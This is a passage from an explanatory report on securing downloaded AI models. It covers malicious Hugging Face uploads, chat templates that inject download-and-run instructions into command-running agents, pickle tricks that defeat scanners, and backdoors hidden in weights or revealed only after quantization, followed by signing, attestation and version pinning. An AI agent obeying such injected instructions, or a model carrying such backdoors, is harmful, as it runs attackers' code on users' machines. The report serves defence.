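An account called Mir2k published two of the models. Each had an 11.47 MB Windows program after the last block of weights, in a part of the file that the usual software never reads. This program would give an attacker remote control of the computer, but nothing in the file ran it. On 26 November, Mir2k changed both chat templates so that each model began every reply with a command. A user who pasted that command into a terminal would unpack the hidden program and start it.

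The other three models came from an account called timdedid and targeted AI agents that can run commands themselves. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that whenever a message contained a phrase such as "What is", the models' templates added false instructions telling the agent to download and run a script. Hugging Face disabled all five repositories, but Faisal found that a copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama.

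Pinning would have affected the two groups differently. A pin to a timdedid model would have kept the harmful template. For Mir2k, the effect would have depended on the date. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) notes that downloads from before 26 November contained the program but not the command. A user who had pinned an earlier commit would have kept the dormant malware but not received the template that activated it. That user would have been protected only until the next update, and without knowing that the model was malicious.

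The scan found five attacks in 3.27 million repositories, but that doesn't mean only five public models were malicious. About 226,000 of the repositories contained GGUF files, so a fairer rate for the attacks it found is one in 45,000. Pluto Security's fake Qwen2 models used Python code instead, and one copy was still online at the end of October. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, had examined more than four million models and found unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700, or about 1.3%. "Suspicious" covers much more than proven malware, so the number of malicious models is probably well below 51,700, but nobody has a reliable count.

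### Why scanners passed them

Hugging Face runs scanners from several companies on uploaded files and shows the results beside them. In most of these cases, the scanners found nothing. MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny passed because the scanners checked for known malware and dangerous file formats and didn't detect what its Python code would do. JFrog's second model had no pickle file for them to inspect.

Attackers can also damage a file so that the scanner fails but the payload still runs. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two such models, found by the security company ReversingLabs. Python carries out the instructions in a pickle file one at a time, so the attacker put the malicious ones first and a deliberate error after them. The scanner stopped at the error and didn't report the dangerous functions, although Python would have run them before reaching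 it. The attacker had also compressed the files in an unusual format, so PyTorch's normal loading function couldn't open them. Both models had apparently been online for more than eight months. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner.

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a similar case, in which the malicious file used an old PyTorch format. Three days after the upload, every scanner had either returned "No issue" or not finished its check. The supposed weight file was 10,240 bytes. Even a language model with only 100 million parameters, stored in two bytes each, would take up about 200 MB, so checking the file's size would have caught the problem.

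Chat templates are easier to examine because they are ordinary text. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* argues that anyone who reads a template can find added instructions, but that people don't yet treat templates as code that affects security. It counted more than 180,000 compressed models on Hugging Face in January 2026, with about 2,600 distinct templates among them. A hub could have people review that many templates, save the hash of each approved one, and flag models that use any other. The hash would then be useful for safety because someone had read the template it identifies.

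### Backdoors in the weights

A backdoor in the weights contains no code for a scanner to detect, so a tester has to find the trigger by chance. A three-word trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible forms, which is too many to try.

In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a classifier can add a backdoor that no efficient test of its inputs and outputs will reveal. They also showed that, for certain simple kinds of network, even a full inspection of the weights wouldn't find it. This second, stronger result doesn't cover today's language models, and ordinary attackers may be much less careful.

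More recent experiments suggest that inspectors can find some backdoors. In March 2025, Anthropic had four teams investigate a language model that it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. All four teams knew that something was wrong with the model, however. Most people who download an open model have no such warning and can't see its training data.

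In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tried to detect backdoors without that data. Their scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise the examples that created a backdoor. It prompts a model to repeat fragments of its training text, then tests pieces of those fragments as possible triggers. A real trigger makes the model's output unusually predictable and tends to produce unusual patterns in its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word affects the others. The scanner recovered working triggers from several kinds of backdoored model without being given the trigger or the behaviour in advance.

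This is the most practical method so far, but it requires access to the weights and works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response. A model that writes slightly weaker code for one company's projects has no single trigger phrase to recover and no fixed response. The researchers also tested the scanner on backdoors they knew how to create, and a real attacker could train a model to evade it.

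False alarms would be a problem for a hub that scanned everything. Suppose that one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 90% of backdoored models but also flags 1% of clean ones. Among a million models, it would flag 90 of the 100 backdoored ones and 9,999 clean ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. These rates are invented, but they show why a scanner can be useful to a team checking one model and still be hard to use across a whole hub.

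An attacker can also hide the behaviour from a team that tests the model only before compressing it. Developers often compress weights by rounding each number to one of a few allowed values, which is called quantization. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. An attacker can train a malicious model, work out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value, and then retrain the model to behave well while keeping every weight within those limits. The full-precision model then passes its tests, but the malicious behaviour returns when the weights are rounded.

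*Mind the Gap* extended this to GGUF, which has more complicated rounding rules, by using the rounding errors to estimate how far each weight could move. It tested three language models and nine types of GGUF compression, and reported differences of 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting chosen content into answers and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests.

Even if a team pins full-precision weights by the correct hash and tests them accurately, the compressed version can still be dangerous. The team should test the compressed file it will run and save that file's hash.

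### Signing a model, step by step

A digital signature can link a set of files to the person or organisation that released them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, published version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025 and a specification for the format two months later. The specification supports several kinds of key. One option is Sigstore, a free service that lets developers sign with an existing account instead of protecting a secret key for years.

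Suppose that DentalAI, the imaginary dental company, wants to sign toothfAIry before it publishes the model. With Sigstore, the process has six steps:

1. The signing tool computes the hash hᵢ = H(bᵢ) of each file and lists it with the file's path pᵢ. The list, M = (p₁, h₁), …, (pₙ, hₙ), is the manifest.
2. The tool creates a new pair of keys, a private key for signing and a public key for checking.
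3. A DentalAI employee logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub, which confirms that the user controls `release@dentalai.example`. Sigstore then issues a certificate that connects the public key to this address for about ten minutes.
4. The tool uses the private key to compute a signature on M.
5. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log and returns a proof with the time of the entry. The tool discards the private key.
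6. DentalAI publishes the manifest, signature, certificate and proof in one small file alongside the model.

When a hospital downloads the model, its software checks that the certificate comes from Sigstore and contains the address and login provider that the hospital expects. It uses the log's proof to confirm that DentalAI signed while the certificate was valid, and checks the signature on M. It then recomputes the hash of each file and compares it with the manifest. It should also reject files that the manifest doesn't list, since an extra Python file could be harmful.

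Verification depends on knowing which address the signature should come from. An attacker can sign a malicious model as `someone@attacker.example` and obtain a valid certificate, log entry and signature. A tool that checked only whether the signature was valid would accept the model. OpenSSF's command-line tool therefore requires users to supply the expected identity and its provider when they verify a Sigstore signature.

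The public log makes it harder to sign a model secretly, but it doesn't stop anyone from signing a bad one. It arranges its entries in a tree of hashes, so the operator can't remove or change an old entry without changing the hash at the top. Proving that an entry is in a log of N entries takes about log₂ N hashes, or about 30 for a billion entries. If DentalAI watches the log for its own address, it will see any signature it didn't make. This helps users only if they hear about the theft in time.

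### Who signs models now

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used OpenSSF's format to sign the models it publishes in its catalogue, NGC. IBM began signing its Granite language models with the release of Granite 4.0 that October, and includes a signature file in each repository. Both are large companies with security teams, and most models on Hugging Face have no signature file.

Hugging Face lets publishers sign their Git commits, and its website shows a "Verified" badge on signed commits. The signature covers the commit, which is linked to the weights only by a chain of hashes, and Hugging Face's Python client doesn't recompute those hashes. `from_pretrained` doesn't require a signed commit or a particular signer, so the badge helps only people who look at the page.

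Few models are signed, so users have little reason to check signatures, and few do. That gives publishers little reason to sign. A hub could change this by verifying signatures on upload and recording the publisher's signing identity, as package registries have begun to do. Users would then depend on the hub for the expected identity unless they had saved it themselves.

### Records of how a model was made

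A signature on a manifest shows who released the files but not where they came from. A build attestation is a signed statement describing how a particular system produced an artifact. For ordinary software, it typically contains the hash of the finished program, the commit hash of the source code, the build instructions and the identity of the build service. SLSA, a widely used framework for these records, rates them higher when a separate service signs them, because that makes them harder for a developer to fake.

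For some programs, other people can check that a file came from the stated source code by repeating the build and comparing hashes. Retraining a large model, however, rarely produces identical weights. Computers round their sums, so the order of additions matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Thousands of parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and the small differences grow over millions of training steps. Even where developers can force a fixed order, few users could afford to repeat the run.

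A training attestation is therefore closer to testimony than to proof. It can list the settings, the hardware, and the hashes of the training code, dataset files, starting weights and final weights. A user can check who signed the attestation and whether a published dataset matches its hash. If someone later finds poisoned files in that dataset, the attestations show which models used them. But the user can't confirm from an attestation alone that the listed data and code produced the weights.

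In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a partial check called proof-of-learning. The developer saves the weights at many points during training, and a verifier reruns a few short stretches of training between those points. The verifier accepts small differences because the rerun won't match exactly. Other researchers later found ways to construct false records that passed, partly by exploiting that tolerance. Special processors can provide different evidence by signing a measurement of the software they run, but users then have to trust the manufacturer and the chip's protection against tampering.

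Many of the steps after training are easier to check. Converting a pickle file to safetensors or compressing weights to GGUF can give the same bytes every time if the software and settings are fixed. A user with the original weights can repeat the conversion and compare hashes. This would expose weights altered by a hijacked conversion bot. It would also have exposed the program that Mir2k appended to its files, as long as the user had the model Mir2k made them from.

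A truthful attestation can also describe a harmful model, for example by giving the correct hash of a poisoned Wikipedia snapshot.

### Signing tested on the earlier attacks

The table applies when the genuine publisher signs its releases, users know which identity to expect, and their software rejects anything not signed by that identity. Few pipelines meet all three conditions today.

| Attack | Result of the signature check | Reason |
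|---|---|---|
| Stranger registers DentalAI after its deletion | Rejects the stranger's model | The stranger can't sign as the old company |
| Open-OSS/privacy-filter | Rejects the copy if the user expects OpenAI | The attacker can't sign as OpenAI |
| LiteLLM files uploaded with a stolen PyPI token | Rejects them if the thief has only that token | Uploading and signing need different credentials |
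| Thief controls the workflow that signs releases | Accepts the thief's files | The signature carries the publisher's real identity |
| Jia Tan's backdoor in xz | Accepts the release | Jia Tan was an authorised maintainer |
| Model swapped in a squatted Vertex AI bucket | Rejects the replacement if Google checks before loading | The attacker can't sign as the developer |
| Publisher's own model contains a backdoor | Accepts the model | The publisher made and signed it |

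The first row depends on what users knew before the takeover. A team that had saved DentalAI's signing address would notice the change. A new user who found the model in a tutorial wouldn't know which address to expect, and might take it from the repository's description, which the stranger now writes. Similarly, someone who believed that Open-OSS was OpenAI's account for open models could have accepted an Open-OSS signature on Open-OSS/privacy-filter.

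Signing identities are also mutable names. `release@dentalai.example` belongs to whoever controls that domain, so if DentalAI closes and lets the domain expire, a buyer can receive its email and may be able to sign as the company. A GitHub account name can change hands too. Sigstore's certificates for GitHub workflows include numeric IDs for the repository and its owner, which GitHub doesn't reassign with the name, and a strict verifier can check those. Signing with a long-lived private key avoids this problem, but a thief can copy the key or the owner can lose it.

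Whether a signature stops malware published with stolen credentials depends on what the thief can access. Users' installers would have rejected the malicious LiteLLM files on PyPI if they had required a signature that only the project's own release workflow could make. But many projects sign automatically whenever someone pushes a release tag, so a thief with write access to the repository can push a tag and get the malware signed. Requiring a second person to approve each signature makes this harder, though it is inconvenient for projects that release every day.

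Signatures don't help if nobody requires them. In the attack on Trivy, the forged commits lacked GitHub signatures, but the affected workflows never checked for them.

A valid signature doesn't identify a particular version. An attacker who controls a repository or mirror can serve an old model that the publisher signed, including one with a known flaw, or another of the publisher's models under the wrong name. Both pass if the client checks only the signer, but a client that also compares the files with a pinned hash will reject them. A team would do best to verify the signature when it first chooses a model, test the files, and then save their hashes to check on every later load.

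## Updates, withdrawn files and the cost of keeping pins

A team that checks saved hashes on every load keeps loading the same files after the publisher fixes a fault in them. Suppose LangTools discovers that its tokenizer drops the word "not" from some Spanish sentences and uploads a correction. Users who load the tokenizer by name get the correction at their next download. Harbour Translations, which pinned all eight of its references, keeps mistranslating safety instructions until an employee notices the new commit and changes the pin.

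The delay is more serious when a file turns out to be harmful. If the hub removes a malicious model, a program that has to download it will fail. But a server with the pinned commit in its cache doesn't contact the hub, so it keeps running the malicious copy. Critics of pinning argue that developers accept the common danger of running old files with known faults to avoid the rarer danger of a malicious update.

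Automatic updates bring new faults as well as fixes, and a pinned team can still update whenever it chooses. Pins also help after a bad file is discovered, because a team that recorded its hashes can look up which servers ran it. These arguments depend on someone doing the updates, and on many teams nobody does.

### What happened when researchers pinned 20,000 projects

The best measurements of this trade-off come from npm, the JavaScript registry. Developers there usually accept a range of versions for a dependency. For example, `^1.2.0` permits any version from 1.2.0 up to but not including 2.0.0, and npm normally installs the newest version in the range. A dependency with such a range is called "floating", and one with an exact version is called "pinned".

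In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) studied 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other GitHub projects that use npm. They copied each project's dependency list and, in the copy, pinned every direct dependency (one the project itself names) to an exact version. They then used an npm option that ignores releases after a chosen date to work out what the original and pinned lists would have installed on five dates between September 2022 and September 2023. They left both lists unchanged all year, so the results describe a developer who pins dependencies and then doesn't update the list.

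| Average per project | Original list | Direct dependencies pinned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating dependencies, direct and indirect | 432.35 | 427.83 | −1% |
| Automatic updates since the start | 30.30 | 24.86 | −18% |
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 2.13 | 2.70 | +27% |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 | +47% |

Pinning barely reduced the number of floating dependencies because most dependencies are indirect, and a project's own list doesn't control their versions. The median GitHub project had 11 direct dependencies and 150 indirect ones.

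The effect also varied with N, the total number of packages a project installs. In the researchers' statistical model, pinning multiplies the number of floating dependencies by about

exp(−0.519 + 0.084 ln N).

This is a reduction of about 23% for 20 packages and 9% for 150, but an increase of 13% for 2,000. He et al. put the break-even point at 498 packages, and 26% of the GitHub projects were at least that large.

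Pinning can backfire because npm can install several versions of one package. Suppose a project and one of its dependencies both use package C, and the dependency needs version 1.3.0 or later. If the project accepts a compatible range, one copy of C can serve both. If the project pins C to 1.2.0, npm installs two copies, and each may have its own floating dependencies.

The study probably overstates the drawbacks of pinning for a careful developer. The researchers pinned each dependency to the lowest version in its range, not the newest one available that day, so many pinned projects started the year with outdated dependencies. Older versions may also cause more conflicts, in which case the break-even point would be higher for someone who pins the newest version.

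Despite their paper's title, He and colleagues recommend more complete pinning for applications. They advise developers to save a lock file, which records the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency, in the project's repository. About 44% of the GitHub projects had one. But npm ignores a package's lock file when another project installs that package, so library developers can't pass their pins on to users.

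The researchers suggest changing this and asking the maintainers of a few important packages to review updates on everyone's behalf. In their simulation, an attack on one of the 1,000 most influential packages affected 1.93% of npm downloads on average. When 100 well-chosen packages pinned their direct dependencies, the figure fell to 1.35%. When those packages could also pin their indirect dependencies and pass the pins on, it fell to 0.47%. These estimates are optimistic because the simulated maintainers review every update immediately and recognise every malicious one.

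### Fewer dependencies, but larger ones

Pinning shouldn't backfire in this way for model repositories. A hub doesn't choose versions to satisfy several ranges at once, so pinning a tokenizer can't cause the client to download a second tokenizer with new references. Python packages don't have the problem either, because pip installs only one version of each package in an environment. However, conflicting pins can make installation impossible.

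Pinning only direct dependencies is a weakness for models too, as Harbour Translations' unpinned base model and custom code showed. A lock file for a model would have to cover these indirect references.

Pinned models need maintenance, as pinned packages do, but the work is different. Harbour Translations has eight references to watch, not hundreds, so an employee could realistically look at every proposed change. But each change to a model takes more work to assess, because nobody can read 14 GB of new weights the way a programmer can read ten changed lines in a Python package. The company has to run its translation tests again instead.

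It is also harder to learn about faults in models than in software packages. GitHub publishes a database of vulnerable packages, and its Dependabot service can propose updates to them. Model publishers have no equally established way to announce that a tokenizer was wrong or that a set of weights has a backdoor. A company that pins its models therefore has to check the publishers' pages regularly.

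### Builds that fail because a tag changed

A pin can also stop working. Rapaport and colleagues counted about ten million tag alterations, then looked for their effects in Nixpkgs, the package collection for Nix. They found 2,407 packages whose source code came from a repository with at least one altered tag. Package definitions referred directly to 32 of the altered tags.

Seven of the packages that used these tags are the ones mentioned earlier that failed to build without Nix's saved copies because the tag was gone or the source had changed. The other 25 had no mismatch, probably because someone wrote or updated their definitions after the tags changed.

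In all seven failures, the hash check worked as intended. Nix could not distinguish a correction from an attack, so it stopped before building the new source. But a maintainer then has to find the old source or review the new one, and until they do, nobody can rebuild the package, even to add an unrelated security fix. Ordinary users could avoid these failures only because Nix's public cache still had the original files.

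Requesting the source by commit hash might have prevented some of the failures, because a commit can remain on a host for a while after its tag moves or disappears. But the host may eventually delete a commit that no branch or tag leads to.

### Deleted and squashed repositories

Model publishers have a practical reason to delete old commits, because replaced weights still take up storage. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* describes a "super-squash" function that compresses a repository's history into one commit. The operation removes the history of large files, and the publisher can't undo it.

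After a squash, a pin can fail even if the current files haven't changed, because the new commit has a different history and therefore a different hash. A team that saved only the old commit hash can't tell whether the weights are the same. If it also saved the SHA-256 hash of each file, it can check the current files against those hashes and safely move the pin if they match.

The table shows what a client without a cached copy should expect when it requests an old commit.

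| Publisher's action | Request for the old commit |
|---|---|
| Adds new commits | Returns the original files |
| Deletes one large file from storage | Fails for that file, though small files may still load |
| Squashes the history | Fails once the hub has removed the old commits |
| Deletes the reference for a closed pull request | Fails if the commit existed only there |
| Deletes the repository | Fails |

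Hugging Face warns that a squash permanently erases the commit history, but doesn't say how soon requests for an old hash start to fail. In the forum thread *Unable to free up storage*, a user reports that squashing datasets didn't reduce their reported size. The user suspected that an automatically created branch, `refs/convert/parquet`, still referred to the old files. The reported size may also just have been out of date, since Hugging Face says it can take 36 hours to update. In either case, any old files that remain after a squash are not a reliable backup.

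Whole repositories disappear too. In August 2024, Runway deleted its Hugging Face repository for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator. New machines could no longer download the model as `runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5`, even with a commit hash. Copies were available under other names, and a team that had saved file hashes could check a copy against them before switching.

### What a private mirror costs

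A team that can't tolerate such a failure should keep a copy of every file it has approved in storage it controls, and load from there. With this private mirror, the team's servers also don't have to resolve public names when they start. They should still check the files against hashes stored elsewhere, because someone could break into the mirror.

Storing most models is cheap. In mid-2026, Hugging Face charged $18 per terabyte per month for private storage above the included allowance, and listed $14 for customers with at least 200 TB. The table applies those prices to four cases, ignoring the allowance.

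| Contents of the mirror | Size | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour Translations' weights, one version | 14.05 GB | $0.25 |
| The same weights, twelve versions | 169 GB | $3.03 |
| A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, ten versions | 1.4 TB | $25.20 |
| DataComp's images | 450 TB | $6,300 |

A company that runs a few models will spend far more on staff time to maintain the mirror than on storage. A university group that wants to keep a web-scale image dataset may not be able to afford even the storage.

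A second Hugging Face account would protect the files if their publisher deleted them, but not if the hub failed or someone broke into it. A mirror with another provider covers all three cases. The team also has to check that the model's licence allows it to keep and use a copy, especially if it plans to share the mirror with other organisations.

### LAION-5B and the duty to remove data

Private copies cause a different problem when a dataset turns out to contain material that is illegal to keep. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included links to child sexual abuse images, about 1,000 of which the Observatory had confirmed with outside help. LAION withdrew the dataset.

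In August 2024, LAION published Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B. Child-protection organisations had supplied lists of known links to child sexual abuse material and hashes of the images, which let LAION find matches without viewing them. It removed 2,236 of about 5.5 billion links. LAION called this an upper bound on the number that still led to such material, because many had probably stopped working.

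A pinned and saved copy of the original list would still pass every hash check, because it hadn't changed. Anyone who had also downloaded the images might have illegal files on their disks, and a mirror would preserve them after the original websites had taken them down. Possessing such images is a crime in most countries.

Researchers have good reason to want an unchanging dataset, since they can't exactly repeat an experiment without the original data. An immutable identifier, as defined earlier, only has to return the original bytes or nothing, so a curator can withdraw a dataset without breaking that rule, as long as the cleaned version gets a new identifier. Researchers lose access to the original, but for unlawful images that loss is clearly justified.

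Curators can reduce the loss by publishing a hash for each item. A user who has the old list can then check that every entry in the new list is also in the old one, which shows that the curator removed entries but didn't add or alter any. With only a single hash of the whole list, the user could tell only that something had changed. An experiment on the cleaned list won't be identical to the original, but removing one entry in 2.5 million should rarely affect the average results.

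The curator also has to reach people who already have copies. One way is to publish a withdrawal notice containing the old list's hash, which pipelines could check before each run. Attackers can evade this check, but it would work for honest users because their copies are identical to the withdrawn file.

### How many projects pin a model version

Two studies estimate how many open-source Python projects fail to fix the version of the language models they use. Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025), in *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, ran an automatic detector on 200 projects and found at least one unpinned model in 72 of them, or 36%. The following year, *LLM Code Smells* reported the same fault in 381 of 692 projects, or 55%.

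| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with an unpinned model | 72 of 200 (36%) | 381 of 692 (55.06%) |
| Alerts that were correct (precision) | 22 of 23 (95.65%) | 84 of 97 (86.6%) |
| Real cases that the detector found (recall) | Not measured | 84 of 98 (85.7%) |

The increase doesn't show that developers have become less careful, because the later study used a revised detector and a different collection of projects. Some of those projects had as few as three GitHub stars, while the earlier study required more than 20 for the projects it collected itself. The 2025 precision figure comes from only 23 alerts, so two more errors would have reduced it to 87%.

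In the later study, the detector's errors roughly cancel out. The detector raised 15,100 alerts about unpinned models. If the checked sample is representative, the true number of cases is about 15,100 × 0.866 / 0.857, or 15,300. The share of affected projects is harder to correct, because a project counts as affected if it has even one unpinned call, and it may have dozens.

Both studies include aliases of commercial models such as `gpt-4o`, and neither gives a separate figure for models that developers download from a hub. The detector also examines one file at a time, so it can miss a version set in another file. The remaining 45% of projects in the later study haven't necessarily pinned anything, since the detector may have failed to recognise their calls. The results support only the conclusion that unpinned models are common in this kind of software.

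### A reviewed update, step by step

Mahmoudi and colleagues advise developers to record the exact model version with each run and to change it only through a controlled process. For a team that downloads its models, such a process could work as follows:

1. **Propose.** Once a week, a script looks for new commits in each pinned repository and opens a change request with the old and new hashes. For an ordinary update, it proposes only commits that are at least seven days old.
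2. **Check the source.** A reviewer confirms that the commit belongs to the publisher's own branch, verifies the signature if there is one, and reads the publisher's explanation.
3. **Scan.** An isolated machine downloads the files, computes their SHA-256 hashes and runs malware scanners. The reviewer reads every change to Python code, configuration and chat templates, and looks for new references to other repositories.
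4. **Test.** The team runs the old and new versions on the same pinned test data, in the compressed format it will use in production. The tests include cases that caused trouble before.
5. **Approve.** A second person approves the change. The team copies the tested files to its mirror and saves their hashes with its code.
6. **Release.** The new version handles a small share of the work first. The old files stay in the mirror so that the team can return to them.

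The seven-day wait would have kept the malicious LiteLLM and Trivy releases out, because their developers or hosts removed them within a day. It wouldn't have stopped the xz backdoor, which went unnoticed for about five weeks. Waiting also delays fixes. If the team reviews updates weekly, a fix waits seven days and then an average of three and a half more for the next review. It therefore arrives after about ten and a half days, plus testing time.

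That is too slow for a serious security flaw, so the team needs a faster emergency route. This route can skip the wait but should keep the scan, the tests and the second approval. He and colleagues note that attackers often disguise malicious releases as small fixes, and an urgent update notice is a good way to get one installed.

For a rollback to work, the team has to save all the pins for a release together, because restoring the old weights with the new tokenizer would create a combination that nobody has tested. The team should occasionally practise the rollback using only the mirror, to check for missing files. It should also set a date for deleting old versions, and immediately block any version found to be malicious. If a version contains unlawful material, the team should take legal advice and remove it from the mirror and its backups, even if that leaves nothing to roll back to.
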